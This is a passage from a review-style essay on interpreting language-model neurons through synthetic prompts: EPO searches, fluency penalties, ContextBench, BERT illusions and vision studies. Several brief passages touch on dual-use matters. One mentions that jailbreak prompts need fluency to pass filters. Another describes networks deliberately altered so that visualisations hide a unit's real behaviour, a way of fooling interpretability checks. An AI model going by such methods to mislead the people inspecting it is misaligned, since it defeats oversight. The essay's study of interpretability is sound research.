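A description built from twenty strong passages could list all four triggers. Predicting 1 for each trigger and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations. A synthetic prompt would probably end in "copper", and a description based on that word alone would score 0.58. The neuron is easy to summarise with a list, even though the list has no meaning, but its strongest prompt leaves out three of the four items.

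The 0.58 also about equals the average score for human descriptions of Llama neurons. The test texts are not comparable, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a description can score fairly well while missing most of a neuron's triggers.

Repeating the search would help if the runs ended at different triggers. If each run were equally likely to find any of the four, it would take a little over eight runs on average to find them all. For a neuron with 49 patterns, it would take about 220 runs, or roughly 12 hours with the published settings on Thompson and colleagues' graphics card. Real searches find the strongest patterns more often, so finding the weaker ones would take longer.

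Several examples together can reveal a simple rule that is not obvious from any one of them. Choi and colleagues show four passages that strongly activate a neuron in layer 31 of Llama: a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian text about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The subjects differ, but together the passages show that the neuron responds to the letters "ab", as in "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito", and to the Russian equivalent in a word beginning "наб". The best description listed such fragments and scored 0.86, while others that described technical terms or official documents scored close to 0. This neuron is in one of the last layers, yet it responds to a pattern of letters, a kind of trigger expected in early layers under the simple account.

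Token attribution could still reveal the rule from one synthetic prompt, since only changes to the fragment would affect the neuron's activation. The prompt on its own would be misleading if its other words happened to share a subject. Several prompts from independent runs would serve the same purpose as the four passages.

Newer models add a further difficulty, since a single maximum covers only half of a neuron's range. Llama and Gemma use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities:

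a = σ(w₁ · r′) × (w₂ · r′)

The first factor is mostly positive, but the second can have either sign, so activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream and can matter just as much as a positive one. Choi and colleagues therefore described the two directions separately. One Llama neuron activated most positively on phrases about the east, such as "Eastern" and "east coast", and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Activation maximisation would return only the eastern phrases, so a second search, for the lowest activation, would be needed to show that the neuron distinguishes between the two coasts.

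## Does the text have to be fluent to be informative?

A jumble of word fragments can activate a neuron more strongly than any sentence, yet a reader may learn more from the sentence. EPO therefore penalizes unpredictable text, even though this gives up some activation. Two later studies seem to disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Graham and colleagues treat fluency as half of what a good prompt needs, whereas Cardoso and colleagues found that a fluency penalty did not make prompts easier to interpret. Both studied SAE latents, not neurons.

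### Reasons to want ordinary text

Thompson and colleagues introduced the penalty because a person has to read the result. Ordinary language is a tiny part of all possible token sequences, so a search with no preference for it will almost always produce something unreadable. Readable prompts also allow comparisons that are impossible between two jumbles that differ in every token. For example, two of the layer 27 neuron's prompts differ only in their endings, and the activation rises from 2.27 with "the best m" to 3.02 with "the surprise m".

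Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use a model, reveal more about its mechanisms and reflect more general patterns. They offer these claims as premises and don't test them.

The third reason is that a search can find accidental triggers. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum rises by 6 when the text introduces an example, and by 0.8 for each of several hundred unrelated concepts whose directions overlap slightly with its weights. A jumble of ten fragments, each representing a different one of those concepts, would raise the sum by 8, more than "for example" does. The jumble would reveal something true about the neuron's weights but very little about its role, because ordinary text rarely combines ten such concepts. A fluency penalty makes the search less likely to return such a jumble.

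But the fluency penalty does not exclude every shortcut, because a shortcut can be fluent. In another of Graham and colleagues' tasks, the search rewrites one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different next word. They checked 20 stories by hand and found that EPO had simply inserted the target word in 8 of them, as often as GCG had with no penalty.

### Reasons to do without it

A fluency penalty can also hold the search back, because it favours fairly predictable text at every step, even when the way to a better input runs through less predictable text. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the reasons for fluency in attacks on chat models apply here. An attacker needs fluent text to get past filters that reject improbable prompts, and there are many odd ways to make a model misbehave. A search for a latent's strongest input has no filter to get past, and its target is one specific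 place inside the model. But a specific target can still have accidental triggers, as the invented neuron above does, and Cardoso and colleagues note that latents interfere with one another, especially at low activations.

Fluency may also come entirely from words unrelated to the unit, as it did for the Gemma latents that depended on only a few tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to one rare token in a twelve-token prompt. That token has a surprise of 12 nats and the other eleven have 6 nats each, so the mean is 6.5, too high for normal text by Thompson and colleagues' standard. If the search replaces the eleven with predictable filler at 2 nats each, the mean falls to 2.8, below the average for the Pile. The prompt now looks natural, but the reader learns nothing more about the neuron.

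Less fluent prompts can be informative too, as Thompson and colleagues' results for two neurons show. The readable prompts for the layer 12 neuron end in "not escaped entirely un", so they don't show whether "entirely" has to come just before "un". A less fluent prompt, with a perplexity of 642, ends in "not entirely escaped un" and has a higher activation (6.00, against 4.95 for the best readable prompt), so the order of "escaped" and "entirely" is probably not essential. For the layer 27 neuron, the readable "I think Jace is the surprise m" and the garbled "ALL predict JLO being the first m" share almost no words, but both contain a verb of prediction, a name and a phrase that starts with "the" and breaks off at "m". This pattern is clearer from the two prompts together than from either alone.

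### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built their benchmark, ContextBench, to measure activation and fluency together. For the part on latents, they hand-picked 205 from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, choosing for interest and variety and excluding latents active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. They sorted these by the three properties that Cardoso and colleagues later adopted for their own sample.

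Each method had to generate text that activated a latent as strongly as possible. The score was the activation ratio, and only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. EPO ran three times for each latent, each time from a different piece of web text, with 36-token prompts and 150 iterations.

Their two extensions of EPO rewrite several tokens at once in different ways:

- **EPO-Assist** gives the task to GPT-4o, which sees the current prompts ranked by activation but no description of the latent. Its instructions are to look for what the best prompts have in common, to write grammatical paraphrases of them, and to try several guesses about the trigger. EPO then continues from the new prompts.
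- **EPO-Inpainting** uses LLaDA, a model that fills in missing tokens from the text on both sides of the gap. In a 36-token prompt, LLaDA rewrites about 20 tokens and leaves the nine most active ones and about seven others unchanged.

EPO-Inpainting would need a change to work well on many neurons. It protects the tokens on which a neuron is active, but other tokens sometimes cause the activation. The layer 12 neuron's activation is measured at "un" but appears to depend on "escaped", which EPO-Inpainting might rewrite. Token attribution by replacement would identify such words but would require extra forward passes.

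The next table shows how much of each method's text fell inside the window and how strongly the text activated the latents on average. An activation of 1 equals that of the strongest dataset example.

| Source of the text | Share of texts inside the window | Mean activation inside the window | Mean activation of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 90% | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| EPO-Assist | 86% | 3.56 | 3.54 |
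| EPO-Inpainting | 86% | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| GCG | 41% | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o, given a description and examples | 43% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Dataset examples | 79% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These figures cover only the 102 latents from Gemma. Graham and colleagues report win rates between methods for the same 102, so those results also seem to cover only half of the benchmark and exclude Llama.

The extensions' lead over plain EPO is less certain than EPO's lead over GPT-4o and the dataset examples. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate against plain EPO is 47% to 66% for EPO-Assist and 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting. Neither extension put a larger share of its text inside the window than plain EPO did, although this share doesn't distinguish prompts that are too odd from prompts that are too predictable.

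The averages call for some caution. One dataset example scores 35.38, which should be impossible if the score is a share of the strongest example's activation. The denominator must be too low for some latents, and a few such cases can raise an average a lot. The win rates are safer because every method's score for a given latent has the same denominator.

GPT-4o wrote one or two complete sentences at a time and was instructed to keep them fluent, but 57% of its texts fell outside the window. For 27 of the 102 latents, it had no valid text. Most of the rejected texts were probably too predictable rather than too strange, so the window excludes some of the most readable text along with the repetition it is meant to filter out.

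The prompts were sometimes more informative than the existing evidence. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to present-day celebrities, but prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. For another latent, the public description misled GPT-4o, while the prompts from EPO and its extensions showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". Graham and colleagues did not check whether an unpenalised search would have revealed the same thing in either case.

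Synthetic inputs improved less on the strongest dataset examples for latents that depend on one or a few words. For the 28 latents with a narrow vocabulary and activation concentrated on single tokens, the best method in each group averaged 1.7 to 2.1 times the activation of the strongest dataset example. For the 11 with a varied vocabulary and activation spread over several tokens, it averaged 3.7 to 8.2 times. This fits the idea that surrounding text adds little when a single word triggers the latent. Fluency probably matters least for these latents and most for those that respond to a phrase or a subject.

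### What cross-entropy misses

The window is useful only if cross-entropy measures fluency. Graham and colleagues support this with a correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and human ratings of 80 texts. Five people rated the texts from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural), and they agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.95 for their averages.

However, the 80 texts were sentences from the story task, not prompts for latents. They came from four methods, including GPT-4o and EPO, with 20 texts from each, and the methods differ a lot in fluency. If the ratings and cross-entropy both put the methods in the same order, with no overlap between them, but were unrelated within each method, the rank correlation would still be 0.94. The methods surely do overlap in fluency, so cross-entropy probably tracks the ratings within a method better than this. But the correlation can't show whether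 cross-entropy distinguishes a clear EPO prompt from a slightly less clear one, as a reader of the frontier has to do.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that perplexity tends to be higher for short texts, that repeated passages lower it without improving the text, and that punctuation can change it considerably. All three effects matter for synthetic prompts, which are short, often repeat a trigger and often contain stray punctuation. Because of the length effect, the limit of 9 is easier to meet for ContextBench's 36-token prompts than it would be for Thompson and colleagues' 12-token prompts.

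*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of a handful of generated texts. A repetitive text and one with very simple words and structure had the lowest, and a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. According to the paper, a new word always raises perplexity, especially in a short text with little context. A neuron that responds to an unusual combination of words needs exactly this type of sentence, which the perplexity penalty discourages.

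Cross-entropy also depends on which model computes it. Graham and colleagues list this among their benchmark's limitations, together with a bias towards generic sentences.

### Adding a penalty to GCG

Cardoso and colleagues separated two possible benefits of a fluency penalty. It might help the search by steering it away from dead ends full of gibberish, or it might help the reader.

For the first, they ran GCG on their 50 hard latents from layers 17, 21 and 25 with fluency penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, each held constant throughout a run. Larger penalties led to lower activation relative to the strongest dataset example, so the penalty did not help the search escape from dead ends. The lower activation doesn't show that the prompts got worse, though, because the penalty is designed to trade activation for fluency.

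A constant penalty is harsher than those in EPO, which keeps some slots almost free of penalty, and ADAPT, which applies most of its penalty late in the search. Cardoso and colleagues note that their experiment therefore does not directly test ADAPT's schedule.

### Three raters and 60 latents

To test whether the penalty helps the reader, they rated prompts for 60 latents from Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they rated one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. Fifty of the latents were the hard, late-layer ones from the penalty experiment, and the other ten had prompts that activated them more strongly than any dataset example did.

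The three raters, one of whom was an author, saw an explanation of the latent and its strongest dataset examples next to the prompts. The authors had written the explanations themselves. The raters also saw the three most likely next tokens after each prompt, which helps with latents that mainly make a particular word more likely. They then gave each prompt a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
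| 1 | No pattern that a reader could make out |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | Pattern understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Pattern clearly present, but different from the dataset examples, such as in another language |
| 5 | Pattern obvious and a close match to the dataset examples |

Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.667 is the minimum even for tentative conclusions, so individual scores are not very reliable.

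For plain GCG, prompts that ranked higher against the dataset examples also got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings, even though the search did not favour readable text. Prompts that activated more strongly than every dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable, but the relation was less clear at lower activations. Adding ten latents with very high activations may have strengthened the correlation, because a wider range of values usually does.

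The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, mainly drawing them slightly closer together. This is limited evidence that fluency doesn't matter, because a penalty weight of 1 may be too small to affect latents with high activations, which are common in Gemma's later layers. If a latent's activation is around 100, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 4 adds only 6 points to the score, so the search will reject that change if it reduces the activation by more than about 6%. Cardoso and colleagues do not report how much more fluent the penalty made the rated prompts.

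ADAPT's prompts got significantly better ratings than GCG's (p < 10⁻⁸). The reported test statistic is 4,459.5, but the maximum for 60 pairs of prompts in this test is 1,830. The calculation must have counted each latent more than once, probably once for each rater, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the three raters had agreed completely, the correct p-value would be nearer to 0.001. ADAPT's advantage would still be significant after this correction, but the sample over-represents latents on which GCG had failed, which tilts the comparison towards ADAPT.

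ADAPT's success isn't evidence against fluency either, because its late penalty and its use of the model's own predictions may make its prompts both more fluent and more activating than GCG's. Running ADAPT without the penalty would show how much of the gain depends on it.

### Readable text and recognisable patterns

The two studies can both be right because their raters answered different questions. Graham and colleagues' raters judged whether a sentence sounded natural and were not asked what any unit responds to. Cardoso and colleagues' raters judged whether a prompt showed a pattern they already knew.

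A prompt can be fluent or informative without being both. Cardoso and colleagues also used ADAPT to activate two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and the result contains "Stark magnet first unveiled as the". This isn't a sentence, but anyone who knows the two targets will recognise Tony Stark and the magnet. Someone who doesn't might guess magnets but would be unlikely to think of Marvel. A natural sentence made of filler would be rated fluent but reveal nothing about the latents.

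Readers who already know the pattern avoid most of the difficulty that fluency is supposed to reduce. Someone looking for magnets can ignore ten meaningless tokens, but someone who doesn't know the pattern has to work out which tokens matter. The ratings therefore show that fluency adds little when people are checking an explanation, but not whether it helps them come up with one. Most neurons don't have a good explanation yet.

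The scale also gives higher scores to prompts that agree with the dataset examples. A prompt that revealed something the examples had missed could get a 4 at most, and perhaps a 1 if the explanation was wrong. The prompts that exposed the misleading description of the "1" latent might have scored poorly, although correcting a description is one of the best uses for a synthetic input.

### What a test on neurons would need

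Results for latents may not carry over to neurons, which tend to be harder to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of units from 0 to 100 after seeing text that activated each one and the next tokens it affected most. They rated latents significantly higher than neurons, though randomly chosen latents averaged only 52.8. A neuron's strongest prompt may show just one of several triggers, so higher activation might make prompts less recognisable for neurons than it does for latents.

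A single run of EPO produces prompts for the same neuron at many levels of fluency, so researchers could directly compare how informative they are. Some readers would see the prompt that activates the neuron most strongly among those with a cross-entropy below 5, and others would see the strongest prompt regardless of fluency. No reader would see an explanation or dataset examples. Each would write a description of the neuron, which the researchers would score on new text. No reader should see both prompts for the same neuron, because the more fluent one would help them interpret the other.

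*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests latents without written descriptions, which take time to produce. A language model sees five numbered passages, four that activate a latent to a similar degree and one that activates only other latents, and has to pick out the intruder. For neurons, the four could be EPO prompts from separate runs and the fifth a prompt for another neuron in the same layer. The fifth would need a similar cross-entropy to the others, since otherwise the model could pick it out by its fluency alone.

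Readers who guessed would find the intruder 20% of the time. If they found it in 60% of the fluent sets and 45% of the others, a study would need about 170 neurons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four runs on each neuron would take about 38 hours in total on Thompson and colleagues' graphics card, and the same runs would supply both kinds of prompt. Polysemantic neurons would lower the scores for both kinds, because four separate runs may end at four different triggers. Testing whether fluency matters more at some depths than at others would require about 170 neurons in each group of layers.

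## Does the strongest input show what the neuron usually does?

A prompt can be fluent and easy to interpret but still mislead a reader about its neuron. To get from "this text activates the neuron most" to "this is what the neuron responds to", a reader has to assume four things:

1. No other text activates the neuron much more strongly.
2. The reader has identified the property of the text that causes the activation.
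3. The same property accounts for the neuron's weaker activations.
4. The property occurs in the ordinary text that the model processes.

Searches often miss the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, as the sixty runs on the layer 10 neuron of Pythia-12B showed, but repeating the search makes this less likely. The other assumptions can be false even when a search finds the text with the highest possible activation.

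### How little a maximum implies

A function's highest point says very little about its other values, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and has to predict the activation on every other input. A guess halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. No cleverer rule can guarantee a better result. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit with the same highest and lowest points on which the rule's largest error is at least

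(f_max − f_min) / 2

The proof applies to trained neural networks. It also shows that we can't be guaranteed to tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

Two invented units show why. Let x₁ measure how clearly a text introduces an example and x₂ how clearly it opens a bracket, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The example unit f and the bracket unit g both reach their maximum of 1 on "(for example" and their minimum of 0 on text with neither the bracket nor the phrase. On "for example" without a bracket, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A reader who saw only the strongest prompt could not tell the two units apart. It is similarly unclear what the layer 10 neuron responds to, since half of its published prompts contain an open bracket.

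The theorem is about images, whose pixels vary continuously, but the argument is even simpler for a finite set of texts, because knowing the highest and lowest activations only tells us that the others lie between them. But the theorem describes the worst case, and a real neuron may be much more predictable. Researchers also usually know more than the maximum. For example, token attribution on a twelve-token prompt adds 384 activations for similar prompts, and replacing the bracket would be enough to distinguish f from g.

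### Can people identify the cause?

Two studies of the image classifier GoogLeNet tested whether synthetic inputs help people identify the cause of a unit's activation better than dataset examples do. A unit here is a whole channel, with its activation averaged over the image.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little. Participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates the unit. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Only ten people took part, but the gap was wider in a second experiment with 23. Familiarity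 with convolutional networks made no significant difference, nor did choosing units known for clear visualisations.

The test photographs came from the same extreme as the reference photographs, so participants could have matched them by things that often appear with the trigger, such as a typical background. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which such cues would help less. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The 323 participants, all crowd workers, had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

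| Study and condition | Synthetic references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, 9 strong and 9 weak images | 72% | 91% | not reported |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, 1 strong image | 64% | 73% | not reported |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

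In the patch task, photographs no longer had an advantage over synthetic images, and the two were about equally helpful. Both helped only slightly more than having no references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63% of the time.

Text differs from images in ways that could help either kind of evidence. Synthetic images look strange to most people, whereas a fluent prompt reads almost like a normal sentence. A corpus passage may contain a hundred words that have nothing to do with the neuron, so leaving them out could help more than leaving out the irrelevant parts of a photograph. Researchers can also replace words and measure the effect, without asking anyone to guess. But Cardoso and colleagues' ratings don't show whether readers can work out a cause from prompts alone. The vision results are therefore a good reason to compare synthetic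 prompts with dataset examples before claiming that synthetic prompts isolate causes better.

### Weaker activations

The layer 10 neuron's link with examples holds only above an activation of 5, and images have a similar problem. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units from nine models. Photographs were better references than synthetic images wherever the researchers tested both.

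For two of the models, they then replaced the strongest and weakest test photographs with ones at about the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation, keeping the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. The 99th percentile is still a very strong activation, since only about 10,000 photographs in a million would activate the unit more. The units people understood best in the easier version were not always the ones they understood best in the harder one.

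The less extreme photographs might come from a separate group with its own trigger. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and a smooth tail, which they took as evidence against separate groups. However, several triggers with overlapping ranges of activation would also produce a smooth tail, so this check does not rule out polysemantic units.

The same data include a comparison by depth, though only with photographs as references. In seven of the nine models, a layer's position did not reliably predict how well people did. In the other two, which were trained on 400 million captioned images, people did better on later layers. The rank correlation between layer position and accuracy was 0.39 for one and 0.64 for the other, a vision transformer whose tested units came from its feed-forward layers.

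There is similar evidence for neurons in language models. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduced ROTATE, which describes a neuron from its weights, and compared ROTATE's descriptions with two kinds written from strongly activating passages. The test covered 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model read a passage that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. It then chose again with the descriptions in the opposite order, and the result was a tie if the two choices differed.

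On the 100 strongest passages from the Pile, ROTATE was nearly tied with descriptions written from top passages and the tokens that the input weights favour. Its lead was clearer on passages ranked 100 to 500, where it also won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. Descriptions based on extreme passages therefore seem to fit less well even slightly below the maximum. However, the test used only passages that activate the neuron, so it favours descriptions that list many concepts and does not penalise the wrong ones. ROTATE probably benefits from this because it combines up to 50 components per neuron.

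### One BERT unit, three descriptions

Dataset examples can mislead even when they form a clear pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's vector at the marker that opens the text. They chose one entry of that vector and listed the ten sentences from each corpus with the highest values for that entry.

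For entry 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences in a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those in a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear, consistent description, but a different one for each corpus. Across pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases, so often no pattern was clearly the strongest.

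Patterns appeared about as often for random directions, which there was no reason to expect to be meaningful, as for single entries. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single entries, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be alike. The pattern they share can therefore differ between corpora, and it may not be what the direction represents.

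Synthetic inputs are open to the same error. A search can go beyond the passages in a corpus, but it still returns extreme cases from one region of possible text, which depends partly on the starting prompt and the fluency penalty. For the layer 17 neuron, for example, EPO found variants of one television advertisement. If readers can find themes in random directions, a theme in a neuron's prompts is weak evidence that the neuron represents it. One could test this by running EPO on both neurons and random directions and checking whether readers who don't know which is which find themes equally often. Thompson and colleagues cite the BERT study both as a reason to search beyond a corpus and as a warning that the highest-activating prompts may not be typical.

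The study is limited as evidence about neurons because its units are entries of the last layer's output rather than MLP neurons. These entries may behave more like random directions, since no nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The researchers looked at earlier layers (2 and 7) only informally. They report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit from 25 randomly selected units, but the counts in their table add up to 25 sets of sentences over all four corpora, so the average probably comes from fewer units.

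Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some more reliable patterns by using the whole range of activations. They divided each of four corpora into five bands by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs in any one corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce this in 1.7% of pairs in a single corpus and almost never in all four, so some units track words consistently. The ten strongest sentences for each unit would not show which units these are.

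### Triggers that ordinary text does not contain

A stacked prompt such as "example f.ie." can mislead. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum starts at −1 and rises by 4 for "example" and by 4 for "i.e.". A text with one phrase gives an activation of 3, and the stacked prompt, with both, gives 7. Someone who saw only the stacked prompt might conclude that the neuron requires both phrases or dismiss an activation of 3 as background. In ordinary text, where the phrases rarely occur together, 3 is the neuron's normal response to either phrase.

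A more serious possibility is that the strongest input activates the neuron through a mechanism that ordinary text never uses. Geirhos and colleagues built such a mechanism into GoogLeNet by adding a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and using its output to switch a unit between two inputs. On photographs, the altered unit responded to feathers, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. A similar change made the visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

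Their other method needs no classifier. They gave each unit in one layer of a different network an extra part that stays at zero unless the unit's activation is higher than any photograph produced. The search for a visualisation pushes the activation beyond that point, so the extra part determines the result. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

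Someone has to alter a network on purpose to produce these effects, and Geirhos and colleagues present them as proof that visualisations can fail to reflect normal behaviour. The equivalent for text would be easiest to build around gibberish, which a small classifier could detect. Requiring fluent prompts makes that harder, but it protects less against the extra part that stays at zero, because EPO's prompts activated the layer 10 neuron more than anything in the corpus did, even at ordinary levels of fluency.

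They also looked for a similar separation in the unaltered network. In every layer, they compared the activations from the visualisation of each object class with those from photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat were about as different from those for a real cat as the activations for a pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

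One could run the same check on a language model. For a neuron in layer 10, the comparison would cover layers 1 to 9. Twelve-token pieces of real text that strongly activate the neuron would set the upper reference point, and unrelated pieces would set the lower one. The check would be especially useful for late neurons, because they have more layers before them where the model could process a synthetic prompt differently from ordinary text. High similarity would not prove that a prompt is representative, as Geirhos and colleagues point out about their own test, but low similarity would be a clear warning.

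Unnatural triggers are useful for learning how a model might react to unusual or hostile input, and Thompson and colleagues give this as a reason to use their method. These triggers mislead only when someone treats them as evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary text. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but advise against using them to confirm one.

### More starts, more variety, more levels

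Running EPO from many random prompts helps to find other strong triggers, but every run still optimises for high activation, so more runs reveal little about weak activations. Different starting points can also lead to the same result. ROTATE kept returning the same component of a neuron's weights when its optimisation was repeated from new starting points. Blocking the tokens that contributed most to each component before searching for the next solved this.

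EPO could use the same idea, since it can already reject prompts that contain chosen words, as it did when the target was the next token "dog". For the layer 10 neuron, a second round would reject "example", "e.g.", "i.e." and their misspellings. If the best prompts still produced activations above 5, the neuron would have a strong trigger that the current description misses.

In vision, researchers also optimise several images together and reward differences among them. A version for prompts t₁ to tₘ could maximise

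Σ f(tᵢ) − μ · Σ s(tᵢ, tⱼ)

where the second sum is over pairs of prompts, s measures how similar two prompts are, and μ sets how much similarity costs. The choice of s matters. If it compares words, the search can satisfy it by changing filler that has no effect on the neuron. Thompson and colleagues would prefer prompts that activate the neuron through different attention heads and earlier neurons, which would require a measure of the model's internal workings.

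Diversity may not be enough to make synthetic inputs as useful as real ones. The 2021 patch experiment used a diversity objective to generate its nine synthetic images, and they helped people no more than photographs did. The 2023 comparison also used a diversity term, and its synthetic images did worse than photographs.

Examples from several activation levels address weaker responses directly. Researchers who use dataset examples often include passages from various percentiles, and they can draw them from more than one corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. A search could also aim for a chosen level a instead of the maximum:

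score(t) = −|f(t) − a| − λ · C(t)

Runs with a = 3 on the layer 10 neuron would show some of the unrelated text that activates it moderately, but not how common each kind is, because a search returns whatever text it can reach, however rare in practice. Finding out what the neuron usually does requires a sample of real text.

### Testing "responds to phrases introducing an example"

The ROTATE researchers tested each description on 40 matching and 40 neutral sentences, using the method described earlier for a Gemma neuron. A description passed if the neuron's highest activation per sentence averaged significantly higher for the matching group (one-sided t-test, 5% level).

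For the layer 10 neuron, the hypothesis is that phrases introducing an example produce activations above 5. The neutral sentences should include near misses, because a description that is slightly wrong will still pass against unrelated text. A few pairs of this kind would be:

| New sentence | Predicted activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pack something warm, for example a scarf. | Above 5 | The ordinary case |
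| Pick a citrus fruit, say a lime. | Above 5 | Whether less common wording works |
| Pack something warm, ideally a scarf. | Below 5 | Whether the sentence works without the phrase |
| Her courage set an example to us all. | Below 5 | Whether the word "example" is enough |
| Enter the total weight (in grams). | Below 5 | Whether a bracket and a quantity are enough |

The sentences in the two groups should be equally long, since a longer sentence gives the neuron more positions where it could activate strongly. The person or model writing them also needs a quota for each type of phrase, or most of the matching sentences will contain "for example" and the test will mostly repeat one case. Running the model on 80 sentences of 15 tokens takes 1,200 tokens, less than 1/700 of the tokens in a single EPO run.

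A significant difference between averages is a low standard. Suppose 12 of the 40 matching sentences reach an activation of 8, and the other 28 stay around 0.5, like the neutral ones. The averages are 2.75 and 0.5, so the description passes easily, though it is wrong about 70% of the matching sentences. Counting the sentences above 5 would show this. So would comparing every matching sentence with every neutral one, as in the vision experiments. The matching sentence would have the higher activation in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

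The test also needs a control with the wrong description. In ROTATE's results, 46% to 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, but the random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time. That baseline is far above the 5% expected from the significance level, perhaps because any two groups of sentences on different subjects activate a neuron to somewhat different degrees. Repeating the procedure with descriptions of other neurons in the same layer would show how often a wrong description passes.

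Written sentences can test whether example phrases activate the neuron, but they are poor evidence that activations above 5 come from example phrases. Suppose 28 of the 40 matching sentences and 2 of the 40 neutral ones exceed 5. If one in 500 sentences of ordinary text introduces an example, 100,000 sentences contain 200 that do, and about 140 of these would exceed 5. At the neutral rate of 5%, about 4,990 of the others would too, so fewer than 3% of the high activations would come from example phrases. Even if none of the 40 neutral sentences exceeded 5, the true rate for neutral sentences could be as high as 7%.

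To test the description on real text, researchers can run the model on several corpora, take a random sample of passages with activations above 5 from each, and have readers who don't know the hypothesis sort the passages by what they have in common. They should also sample passages with activations between 2 and 5 and mix them in, so that readers can't tell which group a passage came from. If example phrases dominate the higher group in every corpus, the description holds for strong activations in ordinary text. The lower group would show what else the neuron responds to, and how often.
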